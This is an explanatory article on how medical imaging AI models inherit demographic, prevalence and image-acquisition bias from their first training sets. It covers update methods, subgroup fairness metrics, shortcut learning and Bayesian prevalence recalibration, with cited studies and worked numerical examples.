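# How Medical Imaging Models Inherit Demographic and Prevalence Bias from Their First Training Data

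## How imaging models are trained, updated and judged

A medical imaging model is a computer program that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray, and estimates whether the patient has a particular disease. Developers train it on past scans labeled for the disease, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. As scanners, patients and medical practice change, the maker or the hospital updates the model, usually starting from the version already in use. Skew in the first training set can therefore persist even after that data is no longer used. A model first trained on too few elderly patients may still miss disease in elderly patients after several updates. The bias that remains is called inherited bias, and how much remains depends partly on what each update changes.

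### From scan to report

A chest X-ray enters the model as a grid of pixel brightnesses. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass the grid through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using stored numbers called weights. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns such as the outline of the heart. The last layer, or head, combines these patterns, called features, into a score between 0 and 1 for each disease. The model flags a disease if its score is above a decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a pneumonia score of 0.62 produces a flag and a score of 0.41 does not.

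CheXNet, a much-cited example, is a 121-layer network of this type. Its developers adapted the final layer to chest disease and trained the network on ChestX-ray14, a collection that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released in 2017. The collection holds 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, according to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026). Software assigned its fourteen disease labels by extracting keywords from radiologists' reports, and later work found considerable noise in the labels.

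To train a model, developers repeatedly run labelled images through the network, measure how far the scores fall from the labels, and shift the weights slightly to reduce the error. Any feature that predicts the label will reduce the error, whether or not it has anything to do with the disease. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, mention a model that learned a shortcut of this kind, recognising breathing tubes instead of the lung opacities of COVID-19.

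What the network can learn also depends on who is in the training set, how common disease is among them, and how the hospital took and selected the images. Public datasets differ widely on all of these, as the comparison of six chest X-ray collections in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* makes plain:

- Demographic skew: Black patients make up 15.6% of a Boston dataset and 5.4% of one from Stanford. People over 80 are 22.6% of a Spanish dataset and 0.9% of the NIH one.
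- Prevalence skew: pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, appears in 28.4% of one dataset and 0.3% of another.
- Image-quality skew: every NIH image is a frontal view, against 64.5% of the Boston images. Scanner make, exposure and the habit of discarding poor images belong here too.

These types of skew overlap. In an example from Drukker and colleagues, a developer who leaves out X-rays from portable machines also leaves out many of the sickest patients, because those are the patients staff image in bed.

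### Kinds of update

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) ranks updates by complexity, from adjusting a model's scores to fitting a new model. The following ranking is finer and goes from the smallest change to the largest.

1. A new threshold. The maker moves the score above which the model reports disease. Every weight and every score stays as it was.
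2. Recalibration. A small function converts old scores into new ones. In Platt scaling, for instance, the new probability is 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)), where z is the model's raw output, and developers fit only the two numbers a and b to recent cases. As long as a is positive, patients keep their order, so recalibration of this kind cannot repair a poor ranking.
3. Retraining the last layer. Developers freeze the earlier layers and fit a new head. The features remain those of the earlier version.
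4. Fine-tuning all layers. Training resumes from the old weights on new data, with every weight free to move.
5. Continual learning. The model trains on a sequence of datasets, with added methods, such as mixing in stored old examples, that are meant to keep what it learned before.
6. Retraining from scratch on pooled data. Developers discard the old weights and train on old and new images together.

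Strictly, the last of these is a replacement, because it doesn't start from an existing version. It removes whatever the old weights carried, but the old images stay in the training pool, and if they dominate it, the new model learns their skew directly.

The choice among the other update methods depends mostly on how much new data there is. *ReclAIm* (2025), a software framework that monitors imaging models and corrects them when accuracy drops, recommends retraining only the head for limited data and minor shifts, and full fine-tuning for large datasets and major shifts. Full fine-tuning carries a higher risk of forgetting, which is the loss of accuracy on earlier data. Intermediate options are to freeze only the early layers or to unfreeze the layers gradually. Feng and colleagues similarly note that a complex update can adapt to a complicated change but may also fit noise, and that simple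 updates often work well because medical data accumulate slowly. A hospital with few new cases will therefore tend to choose an update that leaves most of the first model in place.

A model can forget an earlier task when it is trained on a new one. *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model's weights change freely to suit the new task and may no longer suit the first. Developers treat this forgetting as a fault, but it could also erase a bias learned from early training data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large pretrained models, finds no basis yet for preferring any one continual learning method for clinical use. Most of the direct evidence comes from benchmark tasks in a set order, with little from real change in clinics over time.

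### Why makers rarely start again

Cost is the first obstacle to training a model again from scratch. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) describe two of their own eye-scan models, one that failed on diseased eyes because it had learned from healthy ones, and another that was trained on one make of scanner and failed on others. They called training from scratch an "inefficient non-starter" in both cases, because of the cost of expert annotation, data acquisition and computing, and retrained the existing models instead. Old files can also be hard to reuse, because scanner makers use proprietary formats and the same scan may come out with different resolution or metadata after a change of image-management software.

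The old images are often unavailable. Matsuo and colleagues cite a model whose developers assembled 341,355 chest X-ray examinations from 15 US hospitals and clinics; contracts and privacy rules usually stop outsiders from obtaining such collections. Kumari and colleagues add that developers may have access to source data for only a short time. The whole design of *UniPrompt-CL* (2025), a continual-learning method for medical images, assumes that past patient data cannot be revisited.

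Privacy law can also limit how long an organisation keeps its first training data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must delete or securely dispose of personal data that it no longer needs for the purpose for which it obtained them, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long should personal data be held* explains. The GDPR sets no fixed periods. The relevant article, which Britain's data regulator, the ICO, reproduces, concerns data in a form that identifies people, and it permits longer storage for scientific research if safeguards are in place. A research group may therefore be able to keep its first training set lawfully, while a company that received hospital images for one product may have less freedom to keep them.

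Hospitals can train a shared model without sharing images by passing the model from one hospital to the next. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025) describes an international study of breathing-tube placement on chest X-rays in which researchers trained a model this way and its accuracy improved. This protects patients' privacy, but the later hospitals receive the model's weights without being able to see the images previously used to train it.

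### How to judge a model for two groups

Suppose a model reads X-rays from two groups of 1,000 patients each, using one threshold for both. The counts are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 70 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
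| Share of all patients flagged | 26% | 16% |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags. It is 90% in group A (180 of 200) and 70% in group B (70 of 100). The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags. A subgroup gap is the difference between two groups on one such measure, so the model has a gap of 20 percentage points in sensitivity and none in the false positive rate. Mittermaier, Raza and Kvedar (2023) note in *Bias in AI-based models for medical applications* that researchers usually define bias as a performance difference of this kind.

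Whether a false negative or a false positive is worse depends on the label. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* treats missed disease as the more serious error in screening, so it compares sensitivity between groups for each disease. Many chest X-ray datasets also have a "no finding" label, for which a false positive is worse because it means the model has called a sick patient healthy.

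Both rates change when the threshold moves, but the AUC, or area under the curve, does not. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. A subgroup's AUC depends on which healthy patients are used for comparison. If both patients come from group B, the AUC can be perfect even if all of group B's scores are too low for the shared threshold. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* compares a diseased patient from the group with a healthy patient from the entire dataset, which can reveal this shift.

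Calibration measures how well a model's scores match the actual probability of disease. If the model gives 500 patients a 20% chance of disease and about 100 of them have it, it is well calibrated at that score. A model can look well calibrated overall but be poorly calibrated in each of two patient groups, when overestimates in one offset underestimates in the other. A change in prevalence alone also disrupts calibration, but *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* shows how to correct the probabilities using Bayes' rule, without retraining the model.

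Demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group, is a poor goal where prevalence differs. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante, 2022) gives the example of two groups of 20 people, with prevalence of 40% and 20%. A model that makes no mistakes would flag eight people in the first group and four in the second, and so violate demographic parity. In the larger example above, cutting group A's flags to group B's 16% would leave 160 flags for 200 diseased patients, so the model would miss at least 40 of them. Raising group B's flags to 26% would cause at least 160 false alarms.

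Ricci Lara and colleagues prefer equal opportunity, which compares sensitivity between groups and does not depend directly on prevalence. The comparison still depends on which patients doctors diagnose. Drukker and colleagues describe clinics with poor COVID-19 tests, where only very sick patients receive a diagnosis. These patients' X-rays are easier to read, so an unbiased model would appear more sensitive there than elsewhere. When groups differ, developers usually cannot achieve equal flag rates, equal sensitivity and good calibration at the same time.

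An update can improve a model's average performance while making it worse for one group. Feng and colleagues warn that methods that guarantee better average performance over time do not guarantee this for each subpopulation. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, therefore asks developers to repeat every pre-deployment test whenever they refine a model.

### What counts as inherited bias

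Drukker and colleagues list 29 sources of bias, from data collection to deployment. One of them, "inherited/error propagation bias", arises when one model's output is another model's input, as when a program that outlines the lungs feeds a program that classifies them. It also arises when developers train a model incrementally, freezing some of its weights while fine-tuning the rest on successive datasets, and biases in the earlier datasets pass into the final version.

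One example of incremental training is a model for diagnosing COVID-19. It was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Its developers then fine-tuned it on ChestX-ray14, on a pneumonia dataset from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and finally on their own hospital's X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. *Predicting intensive care need for COVID-19 patients using deep learning* used the same sequence for a related task. It reports 1.2 million photographs in the first dataset, fourteen disease types in the second, and a pneumonia prevalence of about 24% in the third.

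The middle steps are not fully independent. Matsuo and colleagues report that the RSNA images came from ChestX-ray14, so the model was trained twice on images from the same NIH patients, hardly any of whom were over 80. It is unclear whether this harmed elderly patients with COVID-19. The in-house images may have made up for the shortage, and Drukker and colleagues say only that biases "could have been propagated"; they did not measure any.

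To measure inherited bias, one needs a comparison. It is the part of a disparity in an updated model that would be absent had the earlier version learned from data without the skew. Imagine two models that receive exactly the same update, one from a skewed start and one from a balanced start:

inherited bias = subgroup gap after the skewed start − subgroup gap after the balanced start

If the first gap is 20 points and the second is 12, then 8 points are inherited. The other 12 have some other cause, and cleaning the first training set would not have removed them.

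A model that keeps learning can also acquire new bias, or more of the old, if the new data are biased, as Mittermaier and colleagues point out. A hospital that fine-tunes a sound model on images with careless labels for one group will create a performance gap between groups that did not come from the first training set.

Drift can also make a model less accurate for one group, even if the model's weights never change. Kumari and colleagues distinguish three kinds, any of which can have this effect: changes in the images (such as a new stain for tissue slides), in how often each label occurs, and in what an image indicates, as when doctors revised which chest X-ray findings pointed to COVID-19. Drift can make an inherited weakness more harmful without enlarging it. If a model has always missed disease more often in people over 80 than in younger people, the number of missed cases will rise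 as a clinic's patients age, even though the gap in sensitivity between the two groups stays the same.

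## How demographic and image-quality skew enters the first model

Skew in the first training set can produce a biased model in three ways. The data may include too few patients from a group for the model to learn how disease looks in them. Disease labels may be more common in one group than in another, so the model uses a trait of the group as a shortcut for predicting disease. Or staff may image one group with different machines or settings, which changes how clearly disease shows and what other clues the image contains. These often act together, and the size of a performance gap between groups is not enough to tell which of them caused it.

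### Too few examples of one group

Training reduces the average error over all images, so a group influences the model in proportion to its size. If group A supplies 95% of the images and group B supplies 5%, then:

average error = 0.95 × (error in A) + 0.05 × (error in B)

If group A makes up 95% of the training data and group B makes up 5%, a change in the model's weights that lowers A's error by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.15 still reduces the average error by 0.0095 − 0.0075 = 0.002, so training will tend to make that change. A small group also provides fewer examples of how a disease varies from patient to patient.

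Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues tested the effect of such a shortage in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They varied the proportion of women in chest X-ray training sets from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Their main model had the same design as CheXNet and was also trained on ChestX-ray14. The male and female sets contained equal numbers of images of each disease, so differences in prevalence could not explain the results. The team repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and measured AUC separately for men and women.

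Models performed worse on the sex that was missing from their training data. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training images, the models' average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. A balanced set, however, worked about as well for each sex as a set containing only that sex. The pattern also held for two other network designs and for CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection from Stanford.

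The experiment shows that imbalance can cause a gap, but the large public collections are closer to balance than the sets that caused it. Women account for 43.5% of the images in ChestX-ray14. *CLARiTy* (2025), a model tested on that collection, had an AUC of 0.825 for men and 0.824 for women at the higher of its two image resolutions. These figures are averages over many diseases, so larger gaps in opposite directions for particular diseases could cancel out.

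In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) found performance gaps between men and women that underrepresentation alone could not explain. They trained separate models for each disease on sets with no women, half women or only women. If underrepresentation were the whole cause, the majority sex should have had the higher AUC, but for most diseases it did not. In the NIH data, models detected pneumothorax better in men even after training only on women. In CheXpert, models detected it better in women.

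Evidence from other kinds of scan is thinner. *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* (2023) reports that models classifying breast tumors from MRI measurements appeared biased after training on racially imbalanced data, although the groups also differed in other ways that might explain it. Models can also perform better for women than for men, as in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023).

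### A group trait as a shortcut

A model can also be biased against a well-represented group if the group's traits predict the label. Real scans contain too many unknown correlations to isolate this effect, so Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) used artificial ones in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*. They generated 2,002 three-dimensional brain scans by deforming an image of an average brain. About half had a "disease", which was a change of shape in one region. The group trait was a harmless change of shape in a different region, which they gave to 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. A program that used only the trait to predict disease would have been right about 70% of the time.

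The team also produced the same brains without the trait and trained the same network on them from the same starting weights, so any difference between the two models came from the trait. A trait next to the diseased region widened the gap in sensitivity by 22 percentage points and the gap in false positive rate by 20. The model classified brains with the trait as diseased too often and missed more disease in brains without it. A trait in the opposite half of the brain widened the gaps less, by 17 and 12 points.

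Overall accuracy rose from 84.8% to 87.7% when the trait was close to the disease, so a developer who checked only the average would have preferred the biased model. Stanley and colleagues almost removed the gap in sensitivity by giving more weight in training to the rarer combinations of trait and disease, but accuracy then fell to 84.3%. This remedy requires the developer to know which trait is the shortcut.

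In real X-rays, race may serve as a shortcut. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) showed that networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and that body-mass index alone is a poor predictor of race (AUC 0.55). This makes a racial shortcut possible but does not prove that a diagnostic model uses one. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* later reported that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest performance gaps between subgroups. This is a correlation, and some other property of the models could cause both.

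Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing causation in *Drop the shortcuts*. They rotated, sheared, shrank and warped the training images to make demographic traits harder to learn, while keeping the disease labels. In chest X-rays, this reduced the difference in error rate between racial groups by 5%, between age groups by 14% and between the sexes by 22%. The trained models also contained less demographic information, but most of the disparity remained. Training on distorted images often helps a model generalize for reasons unrelated to demographics, so the reduction may not be entirely due to lost shortcuts.

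Some shortcuts harm particular patients without relying on any trait of their group. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more likely to give a negative result when there was no drain. The models therefore did worse on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most need the diagnosis, and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. If doctors treat one group later than another, this shortcut will lower the model's sensitivity in that group, even if the model cannot tell the groups apart.

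### Machines, views and exposure

The way staff take an image can also predict the label. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front, producing a posteroanterior (PA) view. Patients too ill to stand usually have an anteroposterior (AP) view, taken from front to back, often with a portable machine. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analyzed 112,104 NIH images and found that the odds of a label for consolidation (filled air spaces in the lung) were more than three times as high in AP views as in PA views. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the association. Sicker patients have more AP views, and the view also changes how the chest looks, but the analysis could not separate these causes. The correlation alone is enough for a model to learn to use the view to predict the label.

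CLARiTy's results are consistent with this. Its AUC was 0.822 on PA views, 0.803 on AP views and 0.825 on both together. The combined AUC can be higher than the other two because it also compares sick patients in AP views with healthy patients in PA views, and the view itself helps to separate them. A hospital that used the model only on bedridden patients would lose that advantage.

If one racial group has more anteroposterior (AP) views than another, a model that relies on the view will treat the groups differently. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) examines this connection. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that view position was a major contributor to models' ability to recognize race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia,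 Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lotter also reduced a racial gap in missed disease by choosing a separate threshold for each view. Because the thresholds were based on the view and not the patient's race, this reduction is good evidence that acquisition contributed to the gap.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove such clues from the images. They trained models on frontal X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on images from Stanford. Cropping each image to a box around the lungs made race harder to recover from the model's features, lowering the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593. Diagnostic AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.742 to 0.738. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford, but rose slightly on the Boston images, from 0.033 to 0.035. The benefit of cropping to patients is therefore small and uncertain.

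*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a system of AI models to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ. According to its descriptions, models recognize race from how the X-rays were acquired, not from anatomy. The system's top answer was right in only 47% of benchmark comparisons, so this supports Lotter's result but is not conclusive.

Medical images can contain features specific to the hospital that produced them. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) cites COVID-19 and pneumonia models that learned to recognize which institution an X-ray came from instead of signs of the disease. When hospitals serve different populations, these features can also correlate with patient group. Drukker and colleagues point out that imaging equipment differs systematically between continents, so a model trained on images from one continent may fail on patients from another for technical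 reasons.

Skin tone affects the contrast between a lesion and its surroundings in photographs. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight recent models that classify lesions as malignant or benign, and found no statistically significant difference between skin types in AUC, sensitivity or false positive rate. Only 689 of the 5,000 test images with a recorded skin type showed the darkest types, V and VI. A difference in AUC had to exceed about 0.07 to count as significant, so the study could have missed a gap large enough to matter to patients.

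### Gaps in missed disease, then and now

Many of these studies respond to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, in which Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how often models wrongly labeled sick patients "no finding". They trained CheXNet-type networks on three US collections, separately and then together, totaling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. Each model applied a single threshold to all patients.

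In the Boston data, the models missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. They often missed it more still in patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women, who had a higher rate of missed disease than white women. The models also called healthy patients in these groups sick less often, so they leaned towards "healthy" for these patients. If the images had simply been harder to read, both kinds of error should have risen.

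In the NIH data, by contrast, the model missed disease most often in men and patients over 80, though the rate for the over-80s was estimated from only 37 test images. The study's confidence intervals also came from training each model five times on the same split, so they measure variation between training runs but not between samples of patients.

Newer models have similar gaps. CheXzero, a vision-language model, learned by matching X-rays to radiologists' reports, without disease labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compares it with three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists, or better, on three findings, but its rate of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race. On a Spanish collection, the gap in sensitivity between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points for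 31 of 48 findings. The gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48. The most extreme values are unreliable, because some findings appeared in little more than 100 images across all groups combined.

Lotfinia and colleagues carried out the broadest recent test. They took nine existing image encoders (the part of a model that turns an image into features), including several trained on images paired with text. They fitted a simple classifier on top of each encoder for each of 13 chest X-ray findings, making 117 models, then checked for differences between racial groups, both within each hospital and across all patients.

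| Patients tested | Models with a significant racial gap in AUC (of 117) | Models with a significant racial gap in false positive rate (of 117) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both hospitals together | 40 | 117 |
| Boston hospital only | 0 | 107 |
| Stanford hospital only | 0 | 54 |

In the median model, the groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates differed by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays in Boston and 6 at Stanford. The gaps in AUC disappeared within each hospital, which suggests they came largely from comparing patients from different hospitals. Small gaps could still exist, because a difference in AUC in Boston had to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant, and the typical difference was 0.060.

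These results fit the pattern from 2021, in which groups with lower scores overall had fewer false alarms and more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model flagged 50 of every 100 X-rays with the finding in Hispanic patients and 70 of every 100 in white patients. Of X-rays without the finding, it flagged 13 of every 100 in Hispanic patients and 28 of every 100 in white patients. The differences in false positive rate are better established than the differences in sensitivity, which were not significant for race within either hospital.

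The models often ranked patients less well in some age groups than in others. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had a significant age gap in AUC. CLARiTy's AUC was 0.770 for patients under 40 and 0.821 for those aged 40 to 59. About a third of the test images came from patients under 40, but several of the diseases were less common in that group. A training set with many young patients can therefore still have too few who are ill.

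Lotfinia and colleagues also identified a statistical error that could affect older findings. Many patients have several X-rays, and treating these as independent exaggerates the evidence. When the team shuffled race at random among patients, so that no real gap existed, a test that counted images found a significant difference in false positive rate 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% for a test that counted patients. They then reanalyzed nine published studies. In the chest X-ray studies, most of the differences in sensitivity and false positive rate remained significant after adjusting for repeated images, so this error does not account for them.

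### Disputed causes

Researchers disagree about how much of a gap comes from under-representation and how much from faulty labels, real differences between patients or the choice of test data. The answer is probably different for sex, race and age.

The evidence that under-representation causes performance gaps is strongest for sex, because Larrazabal and colleagues changed the balance of men and women in the training data and saw the gap change. For race, Lotfinia and colleagues trained some encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category. The median gap in false positive rate was 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for encoders trained on the ordinary mix and 9.3 for an encoder with random weights, so balancing the encoder's training data did not narrow the gap. But the team always fitted the final classifier to ordinary, unbalanced data, so the experiment does not show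 the effect of training the whole model on balanced data.

Label errors could create a gap or conceal one. If doctors overlook a disease more often in women, the reports will describe some sick women as healthy, and a model trained on labels taken from those reports will learn to do the same. If the test labels contain the same errors, the model's mistakes will be scored as correct. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain this kind of bias, from doctors or from the software that read the reports.

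Weng and colleagues found signs of widespread label errors. In the NIH collection, some patients have a single X-ray and one has 184, and the software may mislabel a follow-up report containing "no change from previous" as "no finding". The team therefore used one image per patient and chose an image labeled with the disease if there was one. This gave a considerably higher AUC than choosing the image at random, which they attribute to cleaner labels. But their rule also makes the task easier, because the healthy images then come only from patients who never had the disease label. The method improved AUC for both sexes, but the team did not show that it closed the gap between them.

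Differences in anatomy are another plausible cause. Breast tissue can hide part of the lungs on an X-ray, and *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that this makes diagnosis harder for radiologists as well. More images of women would not fully solve such a problem. To test this explanation, Weng and colleagues cut off the lower two-fifths of every X-ray, leaving only the area above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. This result and the reversal between the NIH and Stanford data are together strong evidence against breast tissue as the main cause in these two collections. They do not rule out anatomical causes elsewhere, such as dense breast tissue in mammograms.

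The test set can produce a performance gap. When Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other, large differences between men and women appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on. Such a gap depends at least as much on the test images as on the model's weights, so it may disappear when a hospital changes its test set, even if the model stays the same.

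Racial groups in a test set may also differ in age or in how many patients have each disease. Glocker and colleagues (2023) resampled test sets to make the groups more alike. Lotfinia and colleagues say this reduced some of the gaps, while Sutariya and Petersen say the disparities tend to disappear. Resampling helps identify a cause, but it does not show that patients are safe. If a hospital's Black patients are younger than its white patients and the model misses more disease in younger patients, it will still miss more disease in Black patients, even if race plays no part in its scores.

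## Disease prevalence, decision thresholds and recalibration

A model also learns how common a disease is in its first training set. If 30% of the training images show the disease, the model's scores will be too high in a clinic where only 5% of patients have it. Developers can correct this with a short formula, without retraining. But if the first training set had too much disease in one patient group and too little in another, a single correction shifts both groups' scores by the same amount, so the gap between them remains.

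### How prevalence enters the scores

Suppose a network cannot distinguish between 1,000 training images, 300 of which are labeled as diseased. It must give them all the same score. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, is smallest when that score equals the share of images labeled as diseased, 0.30. If the developers had collected twice as many healthy images of this kind, the share would be 300 in 1,700 and the score 0.18, even though the disease would look the same.

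The same thing happens within each patient group if the network can tell the groups apart. Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that ordinary training calibrates a model's predictions for each group to the disease prevalence in that group's training data. This can happen even if nobody enters the patient's sex or race. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained models on Stanford chest X-rays and could recover the patient's sex from the models' internal features with an AUC of 0.98.

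### Correcting for a new prevalence

The correction is easiest to derive with odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A prevalence of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. By Bayes' rule, for a patient with a given image:

odds of disease = prevalence odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the image. It is how many times more often such an image occurs among diseased patients than among healthy ones. If disease and health look the same in the clinic as in the training set, the likelihood ratio is also the same, and only the prevalence odds differ. Dividing the clinic's equation by the training set's equation cancels the likelihood ratio:

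new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

A score of 0.50 from a model trained at 30% prevalence becomes a corrected probability of about 0.11 in a clinic where prevalence is 5%. The score's odds are 1, and the prevalence odds fall from 0.429 to 0.053, a ratio of 0.123. Multiplying the score's odds by this ratio gives corrected odds of 0.123, or a probability of 0.123/1.123. The same correction lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.525.

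On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition, and every patient's log-odds fall by 2.10. This intercept correction is the simplest kind of recalibration, equivalent to Platt scaling with the slope *a* fixed at 1, and it leaves the AUC unchanged. The maker could instead keep the old scores and raise the threshold from 0.20 to 0.67, which would flag the same patients as applying a threshold of 0.20 to the corrected risks. A maker who keeps both the old scores and the 0.20 threshold will flag patients whose real risk is as low as 3%.

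In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker give the formula for any number of diagnoses and show how to use it when the new prevalence is unknown. Their procedure corrects the scores of a batch of new patients using an initial estimate of the prevalence, takes the average corrected score as a better estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. It needs no new labels. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained at 50% prevalence. When the true prevalence was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7%, and the correction raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true prevalence would have given 94.0%.

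### When the formula fails

The likelihood ratio cancels only if diseased patients look the same in the old and new data, and healthy patients do too. Saerens and colleagues point out that for this to hold, developers must have chosen their training cases by diagnosis alone. A set of 500 patients with a tumor and 500 without would qualify if the developers did not favor the clearest tumors.

Whether the formula applies also depends on how the label was produced. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have changed if someone had edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would not change, because the disease causes both the result and the appearance of the lesion. The disease can therefore become more common without looking any different. A doctor's visual rating of a mole as benign, suspicious or malignant would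 change, because it depends on the image. If one of these ratings becomes more common, the mix of images has probably changed. The old scores may then still be right, in which case the formula would make them worse.

Labels from radiology reports are harder to categorize because, as Castro and colleagues note, the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

The patients may also be at a different stage of disease. Hospitals with high prevalence often see sicker patients, whose disease is easier to find, and their patients without the disease may have other illnesses that resemble it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, a third of which found a significant association between prevalence and a test's sensitivity or specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the test clears). In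 pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence.

The same article gives an example in which the likelihood ratio itself changes. A positive exercise test for coronary artery disease had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. In imaging, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a meta-analysis of MRI for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms. This is presumably a ratio of odds, since a percentage could hardly rise that much. A model trained on patients with symptoms would need more than a new intercept before a hospital used it for screening.

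### Prevalence shift in 30 imaging tasks

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested how changes in prevalence affect medical image classifiers. They trained networks for 30 public classification tasks, including X-rays, MRI, endoscopy and microscopy. They drew test sets in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest. The further the prevalences in the test set were from those in the balanced development data, the worse the networks' calibration became. Thresholds tuned on the development data no longer gave the best decisions.

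Temperature scaling, a popular remedy, did not solve the problem. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, which makes all the scores more or less confident but cannot move them all towards "healthy". Godau and colleagues added a constant for each class and weighted the calibration cases to reflect the expected prevalence in the clinic. This kept the calibration error close to zero and cut the rate of wrong classifications by an average of 25%, even when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong.

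These results are a best case for the correction. The team created the shift by drawing different proportions from the same datasets, so the appearance of disease could not change. They also corrected for whole populations and did not compare patient groups. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), a later study of 30 tasks, reports that developers can estimate the new prevalence reliably from data without labeling new images.

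Few developers appear to make the correction. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used any of their datasets, and only one mentioned recalibration. About three-quarters gave no method for turning scores into decisions.

### Two groups and one threshold

Suppose the first training set had a disease prevalence of 30% in group A and 10% in group B, while the true prevalence is 20% in both. The groups are the same size, and the model can tell them apart. The images are equally informative in both groups. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of +2 in diseased patients and −2 in healthy ones. The model flags anyone with a predicted risk above 0.20.

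The model's log-odds for a patient are the log-odds of the prevalence it learned plus the evidence from the image. The prevalence term is −0.85 in group A and −2.20 in group B, a difference of 1.35. The threshold of 0.20 corresponds to log-odds of −1.39. The model therefore flags a patient in A when the evidence exceeds −0.54, so it flags some patients whose images are weak evidence against disease. It flags a patient in B only when the evidence exceeds 0.81.

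The model has a sensitivity of about 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.23 in A, compared with 0.72 and 0.08 in B. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups, so comparing only AUCs would not reveal the difference. If each group has 200 diseased patients, the model misses about 20 in A and 55 in B. The entire 17-point gap in sensitivity is inherited bias, because a model trained at 20% prevalence in both groups would have no gap.

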